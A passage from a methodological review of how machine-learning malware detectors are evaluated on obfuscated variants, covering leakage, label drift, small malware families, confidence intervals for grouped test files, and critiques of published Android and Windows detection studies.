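A file from after the imagined release date should not be in training, even if it is unrelated to every test variant, because it may contain a new programming habit or packer version that the developer could not yet have known about. Liu and colleagues call this temporal leakage and always treat it as a flaw in the experiment, whereas matching features can also occur in real use.

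Splitting files by time reduces several kinds of leakage at once, so its effect is hard to interpret. Larson and Leach trained on MOTIF files that had appeared by January 2020 and tested on 299 later ones. ResNet-50 classified 20.6% of them correctly by family, compared with 45.4% in random splits with the same number of training and test files per family. But the time-ordered split also had far fewer near-duplicates between the training and test sets. The 25-point drop therefore reflects both less leakage and later malware, and Larson and Leach did not separate the two effects. A random split without near-duplicates would be a better comparison, because the main remaining difference would be the age of the malware.

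A sample's label can also change over time. Molina-Coronado and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan their whole dataset and compared the results with older scans. They had set aside apps with one to six detections as borderline "greyware". On the rescan, 28.1% of the greyware had enough detections to count as malware and 27.2% had none. If an original was still greyware when its first variant appeared, a researcher who uses today's label trains on a sample that the vendor might not have recognised as malware by then.

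Training labels should come from scans made before the release date. Test labels should be as recent as possible, because they are meant to show what the files really were. Many studies use one recent scan for both, which gives more accurate training labels than a developer would have had at the time. If old scans are not available, researchers can leave a gap between the newest training file and the oldest variant, so that the training labels would have had time to stabilize before the variants appeared.

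Ready-made components can also bring in later information. DetectBERT, one of the detectors that Tegegn and Rubin tested, uses a language model that its developers had already trained on app code. DetectBERT dates from 2024, while the earliest test apps in the study are from 2013 and 2014. The language model could therefore have learned from code newer than those apps, although the detector's final stage used only older ones. Testers can guard against this by finding out when the component was trained and on what, and by leaving it out of time-ordered claims if nobody knows.

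### Settings tuned on the test variants

If developers choose a detector's settings by comparing results on the test variants, information from the test enters the detector even though no test file is in the training set.

The bias can be large when there are few variants. Suppose researchers try 20 versions of a detector on 200 variants, and every version has a true recall of 70%. Chance alone gives each measured recall a standard deviation of

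$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{200}}\approx 3.2\text{ points}$$

If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 76%. The researchers would report a six-point improvement that does not exist. Real versions of one detector tend to miss the same files, so the bias would usually be smaller, but not zero.

Molina-Coronado and colleagues avoided leakage from the test set by keeping it out of every stage of development, including the choice of features. They chose settings by cross-validation within the training set. When they studied how apps change over time, they also compared settings only on files newer than those used for training.

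Variants used to tune a detector should come from originals that have no variants in the final test. Ideally, the tuning and test variants should also be made with different transformations. Otherwise the developers may choose settings that suit one obfuscation tool and then test on the same tool's output.

Small leaks are common even in careful studies. Dambra and colleagues used 1,000 files drawn at random from their full set of 67,000 malware samples to select useful byte sequences, so some of those files may also have been test files. The effect is probably minor at that scale, but it would matter more in a test with a few hundred variants, where the selection could keep byte sequences that occur only in the test files.

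### Detectors that learn the wrong difference

A detector can also score well by learning some other difference between the malicious and benign files, such as whether they are packed. Many originals are already packed, and if packing is rare among the benign training files, the detector may treat it as a sign of malware and flag a repacked variant for that reason alone. This can happen even in a strict original-to-variant split, which keeps the researchers' own packed variants out of the training set.

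Detectors with static features tend to react to signs of obfuscation, according to earlier experiments on packed Windows malware described by Molina-Coronado and colleagues. This leads to false alarms on legitimate software that uses the same protection.

Dambra and colleagues found no correlation between packing and accuracy, but they also warn that a classifier may learn the structure that a packer produces and miss the malicious part of the program. Both can be true, because a detector could be equally accurate on packed and unpacked files while relying on packing for the packed files and on other features for the rest. Including packed benign files in the test helps to show whether the detector relies on packing.

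Suppose a detector flags 75% of the variants, 1% of ordinary benign files and 40% of the same benign files after packing. Some of the 75% is probably a reaction to the packing. For a rough estimate, assume that the reaction to packing is equally common in malicious and benign files and independent of the detector's other reasons for raising an alarm. If $R$ is recall on the variants, $F$ the false positive rate on ordinary benign files and $F_t$ the rate on packed ones, the share of variants that the detector would flag without the reaction to packing is

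$$1-\frac{(1-R)(1-F)}{1-F_t}=1-\frac{0.25\times0.99}{0.60}\approx 59\%$$

The assumption will rarely hold exactly, so the three measured rates matter more than the estimate. If a paper reports only the 75%, readers can't see the problem.

The source of the files can also mislead a detector, as it did when Chow and colleagues swapped app markets. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes an Android classifier for which the web address of Google's app store was one of the five strongest signs that an app was benign. The classifier performed significantly worse when tested only on apps from that store.

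When malware and benign apps come from different sources, that difference can also hide how quickly a detector goes out of date. In Tegegn and Rubin's time-ordered splits, average recall was 12.9 points lower in the second year of testing than in the first when malware and benign apps both came from Google Play. When the malware came from VirusShare and the benign apps from another collection, recall was only 2.2 points lower. Tegegn and Rubin think the difference in sources, which stayed the same from year to year, gave the detectors an easier way to tell malware from benign apps.

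Taking malware and benign apps from the same source did not fully solve the problem. Tegegn and Rubin's naive package-name detector fits a linear detector to the 1,000 names that best separate malware from benign apps in training. It came close to Drebin overall, and it beat all six published detectors in the split that trained on Google Play malware and benign apps from 2018 and 2019.

Tegegn and Rubin conclude that accuracy depends more on the dataset than on the features a detector uses. The detectors often missed the same apps, which supports this conclusion. In the hardest split, 72.9% of the apps misclassified by Drebin or another detector, RevealDroid, were misclassified by both.

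A similar naive detector would be easy to add to any test on variants. If a transformation leaves package names alone, a detector that uses only those names may recognise many variants, which makes a high score from a more sophisticated detector less impressive. If the transformation replaces the names, the naive detector should miss most variants. If it still does well, the researchers have probably left some other difference between the malicious and benign files, and they should find it before they publish a score.

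## Families with few samples

A test on variants needs at least one original to train on and some variants of it to score. Most malware families don't have many of either. In every large collection, a few families account for most of the files, and each of the others has only a handful.

### A few huge families and thousands of tiny ones

EMBER2024 has 1,616,000 malicious files in its training and test sets, and Joyce and colleagues found 6,787 families among them. Twelve families have more than 10,000 files each and together make up 34% of the malware. Another 3,124 families, 46% of the total, have five files or fewer each, so together they hold at most 15,620 files, about 1% of the malware. The team skipped any file that closely resembled one it had already chosen from the same week, so close copies are not the main reason for the imbalance.

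Other collections also have many families with few files. *BODMAS*, by Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, describes a dataset of Windows malware drawn at random each month from a security company's database in 2019 and 2020. By Rullo's count, it has 582 families, and the 57 with at least 100 files hold nine-tenths of the malware. Dambra and colleagues wanted 1,000 families with 100 files each. They went through more than 44 million VirusTotal reports over nearly three months and found 780 such families.

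| Collection | Malicious files | Families | Small families | Large families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2024 | 1,616,000 | 6,787 | 3,124 have five files or fewer | 12 hold 34% of the files |
| BODMAS | 57,293 | 582 | 525 have fewer than 100 files | 57 hold 91% of the files |
| Dambra and colleagues | 227,296 | 13,894 | 13,114 have fewer than 100 files | 780 have at least 100 files |
| MOTIF | 3,095 | 454 | 131 have a single file | one has more than 100 files |

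The third row understates the imbalance because Dambra and colleagues aimed to download only 100 files per family, however common the family was. The last row is from *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021), which took its files and family names from 644 expert reports by 14 security organisations. Those organisations write about the malware they find important, and nearly a third of the files come from groups that carry out targeted attacks. MOTIF is therefore a poor guide to the malware ordinary users encounter, but its family names are unusually reliable.

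In other datasets, some small families probably result from naming errors. Families in MOTIF have two aliases on average, and WannaCry has 15, so a labelling tool that doesn't recognise an alias will split one family into smaller ones. Errors can also create large families. Yang and colleagues found 8,417 files in an older EMBER dataset under the family name "high", which a program had apparently extracted from the antivirus verdict "Malicious (High Confidence)".

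A family with few files provides little data for either training the detector or testing it. These problems need different remedies, because more training data, real or synthetic, may help the detector learn but does not make the test results more reliable.

### Too few examples to learn from

Rullo tested how well a detector recognizes a malware family when it has only five examples of it, treating each of the 57 larger BODMAS families in turn as a new outbreak. Rullo put the family's ten newest files in the test set and the five files just before them in the training set, and left out everything older. The detector, a version of MalConv, also trained on the other 56 families and on benign Windows programs. The training sets contained about 44,500 malicious files on average.

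The detector caught all ten test files in 34 of the 57 families. In the other 23, it missed between one and nine. In total, it missed 60 of 570 files, or 10.5%, with a false positive rate below 1%. It did worst on the Vflooder family, where it caught one of ten files.

Five examples were evidently enough for many families, or perhaps more than enough. The detector had also learned from 56 other families, so it may have caught some of the test files without the five examples. To measure how much the examples contribute, a tester must also run the detector without them.

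In 2014, Drebin's developers took the 20 largest families in their collection of 5,560 malicious Android apps and removed each family in turn from the training data. Without any examples, Drebin had difficulty detecting the missing family. When they put ten randomly chosen members back, the average detection rate rose by more than 25%, and Drebin detected three of the families perfectly. The developers say this is because members of a family are often the same app, repackaged with slight changes. Some of the test apps may therefore have been near-copies of the ten.

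The two tests differ in their use of dates. Drebin's ten examples were chosen at random, so some may have been newer than the apps in the test. Rullo's five were always older than the test files, which is more realistic, although training files from the other 56 families could still be newer. Files that appear one after another in a single campaign can be very similar, so using the five files immediately before the test files may have made Rullo's test easier.

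Neither test used a really small family. Rullo's families had at least 100 files and Drebin's at least 41, and the researchers withheld most of those files from training. Rare malware written for a single target may be harder to recognise from five examples than common malware. This is difficult to check, because if a family has only five files, none are left for testing after the detector trains on them. In an original-to-variant split, a family with a single known original gives the detector only one training example.

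Rullo then made up for the missing examples with Phantomware's synthetic vectors, which are feature vectors of benign files shifted towards the malware family. Retraining the detector's last layer with 50 of these vectors labelled as malware reduced the number of missed files from 60 to 12, but raised the false positive rate from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family.

A lower alarm threshold would have had a similar effect, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the synthetic examples. One of Rullo's checks suggests that part of the gain was not specific to the family. When the benign vectors were moved towards a different, randomly chosen family, detection was worse for 14 of the 23 difficult families but as good or better for the other nine. An earlier workshop paper that Rullo co-wrote, *Days of Future Past* (2025), generated synthetic examples by a different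 method and reported good results on three real families, too few to show how widely the approach works.

Uneven training data may also weaken a detector on malware from families it wasn't trained on. Dambra and colleagues trained one detector on 16,611 malicious files spread evenly over 670 families. They trained another on 4,821 files from the same families in MOTIF's proportions, so that 29% of the families had just one file. With static features, the two did about equally well on test files drawn like their training files (F1 of 0.957 and 0.961). On 18,000 files from 1,500 other families, the first detector caught 81.5% and the second 65.3%.

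Dambra and colleagues attribute the gap to the families with too few training files. That is plausible, but the second detector was also trained on less than a third as much malware, and malware made up 22% of its training data instead of half. A lower share of malware tends to make a detector less likely to flag a file. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

### Too few variants to measure with

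Suppose a detector catches all ten test files from a family, as Rullo's did 34 times. Its recall on those ten files is 100%, but the tester wants to know its recall on all the variants of that family. If the true rate is $p$ and the ten files are independent draws, the chance of catching all ten is $p^{10}$. A 95% confidence interval excludes any rate so low that a perfect score would have had less than a 2.5% chance. The lowest rate it still includes is the solution of

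$$p^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

A detector that catches only 69% of a family's variants could still catch all ten in a sample of ten. With a smaller sample, a much worse detector could also get a perfect score.

| Test files, all detected | Lowest true rate in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 (the median family size in MOTIF) | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
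| 100 | 96% |

A tester who wants to rule out a true detection rate below 95% needs 72 files from the family, and the detector must catch every one.

The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval hides this problem. For a recall $R$ measured on $n$ files, it gives $R \pm 1.96\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. When $R$ is 100%, the interval has no width, so the result looks certain. The formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) studied the formula in simulated tests of language models, which involve the same arithmetic. Even with 100 test items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

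The calculation above uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider reliable but somewhat too wide. They prefer the Wilson interval, which gives a lower limit of 72% for ten out of ten. Avoiding the textbook formula matters far more than choosing between these two.

Rullo's results for single families are imprecise. A detector that truly catches 90% of a family's variants will score ten out of ten about 35% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't show that it catches nearly all of them. A nine out of ten, with an interval from 56% to just under 100%, is hardly distinguishable from a ten. The results across all 57 families are more informative. If the detector had the same true rate of 89.5% on every family and its errors were independent, about 19 families would have had perfect scores by chance. Instead, 34 did, and one family had nine misses, so the detector finds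 some families much harder than others. Ten files per family are enough to establish that, but not to sort the families reliably into easy and hard ones.

Having few samples also makes it harder to show that one detector is better than another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two systems item by item when both have taken the same test, which removes the variation that comes from some items being harder than others. With ten files, even this method can detect only large differences, because it relies on the files that one detector catches and the other misses. If the detectors are equally good, each of those files is equally likely to favour either one, and the probability that five out of five favour the same detector is 6%. So if detector B catches every file that A catches, it must also catch at least six that A misses for the difference to be significant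 at the usual 5% level.

Even 100 files per family may not be enough for some purposes. Dambra and colleagues decided against a time-ordered test because splitting 100 files across several periods would have left too few in each.

### A hundred variants of five originals

Researchers who make their own variants can have as many as they like, but this does not solve the measurement problem. All the intervals above assume that the files are independent, and variants of one original are not. A detector will probably catch most of them or miss most of them, depending on whether the transformation changes the part of the original that the detector relies on.

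The within-group correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike a detector's results are for variants of the same original. It is 0 if results for two variants of the same original are no more alike than results for any two variants, and 1 if the detector always catches either all of an original's variants or none. Survey researchers correct for this correlation with Kish's design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, gives it as $1+\rho(\bar n-1)$, where $\bar n$ is the average group size. Dividing the number of files by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent files that would provide the same information.

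Take 100 variants made from five originals, 20 from each, with a within-group correlation of 0.8:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100}{1+0.8\times(20-1)} = \frac{100}{16.2} \approx 6$$

The 100 variants are worth about six independent files. Making more of them hardly helps.

| Originals | Variants of each | Total variants | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 6.2 |
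| 20 | 5 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 55.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The effective size cannot exceed the number of originals divided by $\rho$, however many variants the researchers make. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, that limit is 6.25 for five originals. Christodorescu and Jha made up to 5,592 variants of a single virus, but they had only eight viruses. At the same correlation, their whole test would be equivalent to at most ten independent files for measuring how scanners handle altered viruses in general, though it could still measure very precisely how the scanners handled those eight.

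The value of 0.8 is only an illustration. The real value depends on the detector and the transformation, so researchers should estimate it from their own results. Miller made the equivalent estimate for three language-model tests whose questions come in related groups. For one test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. For another, it increased the standard error by only 10%. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups, which in a test on variants is the number of originals, alongside the number of items.

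His correction, the clustered standard error, works directly from the results. Let $s_{i,c}$ be 1 if the detector catches variant $i$ of original $c$ and 0 if it misses it, and let $\bar s$ be the overall recall. Apart from a negligible adjustment, the formula amounts to

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Suppose the detector catches all 20 variants of each of four originals and none of the 20 variants of the fifth, for a recall of 80%. The inner sum is 20 × 0.2 = 4 for each of the first four originals and 20 × (−0.8) = −16 for the fifth. The squares add up to 320, so the standard error is √320 / 100, or about 18 percentage points. The textbook formula, which treats the 100 variants as independent, gives 4 points.

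Even 18 points is probably too low, because this correction needs many groups. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. Bowyer and colleagues also found that intervals based on clustered standard errors were unreliable in small samples.

### Resampling originals or families

Researchers can also get an interval with the bootstrap, by repeatedly drawing a new sample from their own results and seeing how much the score varies. For grouped data, they have to draw whole groups. In the example with five originals, they would pick five at random, allowing repeats, include all the variants of each, and compute the recall. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results runs from 40% to 100%. If they drew single variants instead, the range would be about 72% to 88%, because the 20 variants of each original would be counted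 as independent evidence.

If the detector catches every variant of all five originals, every bootstrap sample also has a recall of 100%, and the interval again has no width. With so few originals, it is safer to count each one as a single result when its variants are either all detected or all missed. If the detector catches the variants of four originals out of five, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 28% to 99%.

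Several originals may belong to the same family, so researchers must decide whether to resample originals or families. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that this kind of decision depends on the design of the study, specifically how the researchers drew their sample or assigned the treatments. Correlation within groups is not enough to make the decision, because data are usually correlated along several dimensions at once.

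How researchers should resample their test files depends on which malware they want to draw conclusions about. Suppose they have 50 originals from five families. If they only want to draw conclusions about other programs from those families, they can resample the 50 originals. If they want to draw conclusions about malware in general, they have to resample the families, because the five families are their sample. Resampling families will usually give a much wider confidence interval. A paper that reports the interval from resampling originals but makes claims about malware in general overstates its evidence.

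### Averaging over files or over families

The size of a family also determines how much it counts in the final score. For example, a test set might have one family of 900 files and ten families of ten files each. If the detector catches 882 files from the large family (98%) and half of the files from each small one, recall over all files is 932 out of 1,000, or 93.2%. The average of the eleven families' recall rates is 54.4%.

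Joyce and colleagues found such a gap when they trained a classifier on EMBER2024 to name the family of a malicious file, using the 2,358 families with at least ten training files. Its recall was 68.0% averaged over files and 39.8% averaged over families. They think the main reason is that the many smaller families had too little training data. The gap could be smaller for detection, because detecting malware is easier than naming its family, and a detector may well flag a file whose family it could not name.

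The average over files is the share of malicious files in the collection that the detector catches. But a group that repacks its program every hour can fill much of the collection on its own. The Drebin paper points out that the overall detection rate mainly reflects the largest families, and four families made up half of the malware in its data. It argues that using equal numbers from each family would be far from reality, so it reports the 20 largest families separately. At a false positive rate of 1%, Drebin detected more than 90% of the apps in each of these families except Gappusin, an exception the overall rate would have hidden.

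Averaging over families stops the largest ones from dominating the score, but it gives a family with one file as much weight as a family with many. The 131 single-file families in MOTIF hold 4% of the files but would make up 29% of a family average, and each can only score 0% or 100%. A naming error that splits a family in two also doubles its weight.

Every family in Rullo's test contributes ten files, so averaging over files gives the same miss rate as averaging over families, 10.5%. The rarest of the 57 families therefore counts as much as the most common. Equal weighting suits a study of new outbreaks, since nobody knows in advance how large an outbreak will become, but the resulting rate doesn't estimate the share of real attacks that the detector would miss. A paper on variants can easily report both averages, and a large difference between them shows that the detector's performance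 depends on family size.

### What researchers lose by dropping small families

Many studies avoid these difficulties by setting a minimum family size. Rullo's minimum of 100 files removed 525 of the 582 families in BODMAS. Dambra and colleagues used the same minimum with some further checks and kept 670 of 13,894 families. When Joyce and colleagues tested classifiers that name families on MOTIF, they left out the 131 single-file families, more than a quarter of the total, because one file can't be in both training and testing.

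Leaving out small families removes particular kinds of malware, such as new families, rare ones and programs written for a few chosen victims, even when it removes few files. Rullo kept 91% of the malware. If detectors do worse on the missing kinds, a score from large families alone will be too high. Dambra and colleagues tested their two detectors on 18,000 files from families that had never reached 100 files. The detector with evenly spread training data caught 81.5% of them, compared with 95.7% in the ordinary test on large families. Part of the drop comes from the small families being new to the detector, since none of them were in the training data, as in any family-disjoint test. On the other hand, at least 20 antivirus engines flagged each file, so the test left out the most obscure malware.

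Pooling small families is often better than dropping them. One small family provides almost no information about a detector, but thousands together provide a great deal because each is a nearly independent piece of evidence. Suppose 2,000 of the small families in EMBER2024 have at least two files. Researchers could train a detector on the older file from each family and test it on the newer one. If it caught 1,800 of the test files, the 95% interval for its recall on small families would be about 89% to 91%. This estimate would be far more precise than one based on thousands of variants of five originals. It would not show which small families the detector handles badly, and the older file would only be a stand-in for the true original.

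Families with only one file can also be included if the researchers make the variants themselves. For a fixed number of test files, making one or two variants of each of many originals gives a larger effective sample size (see above) than making many variants of each of a few.

Pooling relies on the small families being real. In MOTIF, where experts established the correct family names, 577 of the 3,095 antivirus scan reports did not contain the correct name. If a collection takes its family names from such reports, some of its small families will be mislabeled members of large ones, and their relatives in the training set will inflate the pooled score. Before relying on the score, researchers can check a random sample of the small families by hand, or at least look for close matches between the small families' test files and the large families' training files.

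## What detectors scored on variants

The published test closest to training on originals and testing on their variants is Larson and Leach's experiment on AndroDex. A larger Android study excludes the originals of its test variants from training, and two Windows studies test detectors on difficult files without matching them to originals.

### Obfuscated copies of AndroDex apps

Larson and Leach trained an image classifier on the original AndroDex apps and tested it on the obfuscated ones. Accuracy fell from 92.76% to 79.17%.

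The paper doesn't define what the 92.76% measures, so the size of the drop is unclear. Two other results for the same dataset help interpret the figure. The ± values are 95% intervals over ten training runs.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originals, random split | 96.31% ± 0.45 |
| Originals, near-duplicates removed | 92.66% ± 0.89 |
| Undefined baseline of the obfuscation test | 92.76% |
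| Obfuscated apps | 79.17% |

The undefined baseline is only 0.1 points from the score without near-duplicates, so it probably comes from a similar test, which would make it a sensible baseline. Subtracting 79.17% from the random-split score instead would give a drop of 17.1 points, but 3.7 of those points come from near-duplicates in the random split, not obfuscation.

Even the 13.6-point drop probably combines two opposing effects. Obfuscation should lower accuracy, but many of the obfuscated apps had their originals in the training set, which should raise it. The originals in the baseline test were new to the classifier, so the baseline had no such advantage. To separate the two effects, researchers would also have to score obfuscated versions of apps they had left out of training. If accuracy on those were 75%, for example, obfuscation would have lowered accuracy by about 18 points, and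 training on the originals would have raised it by about 4.

Based on the image counts from Aurangzeb and colleagues, about a quarter of the obfuscated malware images have no counterpart among the originals, so this is not quite a true original-to-variant split. The obfuscated benign apps, however, seem to be altered versions of the benign apps in the training set, so the classifier may already have learned to label many of them as benign. That would make false alarms rarer in this test than on unfamiliar software.

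Accuracy alone does not determine recall. If the test used all the obfuscated images, 61% of them were malware, and an accuracy of 79.17% could mean a recall of 66% with no false alarms, a recall of 100% with a false positive rate of 54%, or anything in between. The share of malware is also higher than the 52% among the originals, but that difference alone could change accuracy by at most about 1.5 points.

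Larson and Leach give no interval for the obfuscation result. In their near-duplicate experiment on the same dataset, three training runs left an uncertainty of ±4.75 points, and they needed ten to reduce it to ±1. The 13.6-point drop could therefore be off by several points, although chance is very unlikely to explain all of it.

They conclude that the images retain some signal after obfuscation, because 79% is far above chance. That seems right, since a classifier that flagged every app would score 61%. But the signal may not come from malicious code. Most of the malware comes from the Drebin dataset and the benign apps come from other collections, so differences in age or source could survive obfuscation and help the classifier.

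Aurangzeb and colleagues had reported much higher accuracy on AndroDex, up to 95%. They pooled the images of original and obfuscated apps and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. The training set could therefore include a test app's original or another app obfuscated with the same tool. They also used different classifiers, so the 16-point gap between their best score and 79% can't be attributed to the split alone.

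### Static Android features under obfuscation

Earlier papers disagreed about whether obfuscation defeats Android detectors that use static features. To try to settle the question, Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues tested seven kinds of static features separately in *Light up that Droid!* (2025). They ran apps with no sign of obfuscation through three obfuscation tools, using five kinds of transformation. Two of the 15 combinations of tool and transformation never worked, and the others succeeded on 22% to 88% of the apps.

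The detectors were trained on 2,556 unmodified apps (1,211 malicious) that some of the tools could not process. They were tested on the other 6,260 apps (2,856 malicious), in both unmodified and obfuscated form. Because the training set excluded the originals of the test variants, the study measures how much obfuscation hinders the detection of unfamiliar malware.

The table shows results for four detectors. The researchers proposed the second one, and RevealDroid is an older detector designed to resist obfuscation.

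| Detector | Recall, unmodified | Recall, obfuscated | False positive rate, unmodified | False positive rate, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System functions only | 92.8% | 85.8% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| Permissions, system functions and strings | 92.0% | 88.9% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| Drebin | 91.4% | 87.6% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| RevealDroid | 85.6% | 83.2% | 11.7% | 12.0% |

Recall fell by 2.4 to 7 points. The effect looks smaller on the summary measure that Molina-Coronado and colleagues prefer, which averages recall and the share of benign apps correctly passed. Their own detector's score on this measure fell only from 92.7% to 92.2%, because it also raised fewer false alarms, but the share of malware it missed rose from 8.0% to 11.1%.

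Three of the four detectors flagged a smaller share of both malicious and benign apps after obfuscation. Lowering the alarm threshold might therefore recover some of the lost recall without causing more false alarms than before obfuscation. The study doesn't report recall at a fixed false positive rate, which would show how much could be recovered.

#### Changed features and changed verdicts

Molina-Coronado and colleagues also measured how many of an app's features changed and how often a detector's verdict changed, and the two can differ greatly. About 91% of the features that describe an app's files, such as their sizes and types, kept the same value after obfuscation. But a detector using only these features gave very different verdicts on the original and obfuscated apps, with an overlap of 0.20, where 1 means identical verdicts. The detector evidently relied on the few features that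 changed. It was already poor, catching only 26.5% of unmodified malware. For a detector using permissions, the overlap was 0.97.

The choice of tool mattered as much as the kind of transformation. For one kind, a detector that used system functions had an overlap of at least 0.95 with two tools and 0.31 with the third. Testing with only one of these tools could have made the detector look either almost immune to that transformation or very vulnerable to it.

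#### Why earlier papers disagreed

Molina-Coronado and colleagues give this dependence on tools as one reason for the conflicting results, since many earlier studies used a single tool. They also found flaws in the test sets. Many studies obfuscated malware but no benign apps, and others used different tools for malware and benign apps or took them from different periods. Several papers described their data too briefly for anyone to repeat the experiment.

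Their table suggests another reason. RevealDroid lost the least recall of the four detectors but also had the lowest recall on obfuscated apps, so researchers would call it the most robust or the worst depending on whether they looked at the drop or the final score. Its developers had argued against using permissions and strings because obfuscation can change them, but in this test the detector that used both caught more obfuscated malware than RevealDroid and raised fewer false alarms.

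However, Molina-Coronado and colleagues chose that detector's features partly by how well each kind had performed on the same obfuscated apps they later used for the final test. This probably favored the detector only slightly, because they chose among just a few broad groups of features, but its recall is also only 1.3 points higher than Drebin's.

The study applied only one kind of transformation at a time and did not include packing, although real malware often combines several changes. The 12,157 obfuscated malicious files come from at most 2,856 originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 12,157 unrelated files would. The researchers do not report checking whether the obfuscated apps still run, and they warn that the tools sometimes alter standard library code in ways that may break an app.

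### Adding obfuscated files to the training set

In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues at the Polytechnic of Porto tested whether training on obfuscated malware makes detectors better at catching it. They used six public datasets of Windows files. They trained one group of detectors on two ordinary datasets, BODMAS and the 2018 edition of EMBER, and another group on the same data plus ERMDS, a dataset of about 106,000 files built to test detectors on obfuscated malware.

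The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. It was the best method on held-out files from the training datasets.

| Test files | Trained without ERMDS | Trained with ERMDS |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out files from the training datasets | 97.50% | 96.90% |
| TRITIUM (malware found in real use in 2022) | 96.28% | 95.96% |
| INFERNO (malware made with security-testing tools) | 86.47% | 86.18% |
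| SOREL-20M (files from 2017 to 2019) | 35.46% | 6.04% |
| ERMDS | 9.36% | not reported |

Trained without obfuscated files, the detector had a ROC AUC of 55% on ERMDS, barely better than guessing. Its F1 was much higher, at 83.7%, because of the mix of files. Vieira and colleagues list 30,229 malicious and 76,662 benign files in ERMDS. These numbers are probably swapped, because an F1 that high is impossible with so little malware and such a low ROC AUC. If 76,662 of the files are malicious, a detector that flags every file has an F1 of 83.5%.

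Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) reports that adding ERMDS to the training data improved detection of ERMDS's obfuscated files. The study gives no separate score for those files after the change, but a rough calculation supports the claim. With the corrected counts, about 14.4% of the malware in the enlarged collection comes from ERMDS. If the share is the same in the held-out test files, a detector that misses 3.1% of all malware there misses at most 22% (3.1/14.4) of the ERMDS malware. Recall on ERMDS would then be at least 78%, up from 9%. The comparison is not exact, because the false positive rate on ERMDS's benign files may be above 1%.

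The harm was mostly on SOREL-20M, where LightGBM's recall fell from 35% to 6%. The best of the 24 detectors trained with ERMDS caught 25% of the malware there, compared with 55% for the best detector trained without it. On TRITIUM and INFERNO, the results at a 1% false positive rate hardly changed.

LightGBM's recall on INFERNO fell from 82% to 45% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the drop means little because INFERNO has only 1,432 benign files. That rate allows only one false alarm, so a single unusual benign file can determine the threshold. Another detector trained with ERMDS had 86% recall at the same rate.

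Vieira and colleagues think the obfuscated files made each class more varied and so narrowed the gap between malicious and benign files. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. ERMDS also differs from SOREL-20M in age and collection method, and either difference could have contributed. The researchers could have isolated the effect of obfuscation by adding the same number of unmodified files from the source of ERMDS and comparing the results.

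The 88-point gap between the held-out files and ERMDS has the same problem. Vieira and colleagues did not match the obfuscated files with originals in the training set or score unmodified versions of them, so the gap reflects both obfuscation and every other difference between the datasets. Those other differences can have a large effect. SOREL-20M was not built around obfuscation, and detectors trained on its own files reach a ROC AUC of about 0.998, but the detector trained on EMBER and BODMAS missed almost two-thirds of its malware.

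*One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in detecting malicious packages, where a package is a bundle of code that programmers download and reuse. It used adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data. On newly published packages, the resulting detector found six more obfuscated malicious packages than one trained without them, an increase of about 10%, though a difference of six could partly be luck. It seemed to do worse on packages without obfuscation, which are more common.

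### Malware that every engine first missed

EMBER2024's challenge set contains 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged at first. Joyce and colleagues trained a LightGBM detector on the dataset's first 52 weeks and tested it on three groups of malware, each combined with the same 303,000 benign files.

| Malicious test files | Number | Share of the test set | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
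| Ordinary malware from the last 12 weeks | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families that do not appear in training | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.90 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.57 |

The fall in PR AUC from 0.997 to 0.57 makes the challenge set look harder than it is, because PR AUC also depends on the share of malware in the test. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 94.48% of the ordinary malware, and 99% of its alarms were correct. If the test had contained only 6,315 of the ordinary malware files, the detector would have raised about 5,966 correct alarms and 3,030 false ones, so only 66% of its alarms would have been correct. Its PR AUC would also have fallen, even with no evasive malware in the test.

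ROC AUC is the fairer measure for comparing these two tests because it doesn't depend on the share of malware. Joyce and colleagues consider it misleading for the challenge set because benign files far outnumber malicious ones. It can indeed hide poor results at low false positive rates. ROC AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.954, which means the chance that a random malicious file scores below a random benign one rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. The challenge files are clearly harder, although 0.57 exaggerates the difference.

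The same problem affects comparisons between file formats. The next table shows results for detectors that Joyce and colleagues trained and tested on one format at a time.

| Format | Challenge files | Share of the test set | PR AUC, ordinary test | PR AUC, challenge set | ROC AUC, challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .NET (a type of Windows program) | 805 | 2.6% | 0.998 | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| PDF | 805 | 11.8% | 0.993 | 0.784 | 0.907 |
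| 32-bit Windows | 3,225 | 1.8% | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.969 |
| Linux | 386 | 11.4% | 0.993 | 0.601 | 0.931 |
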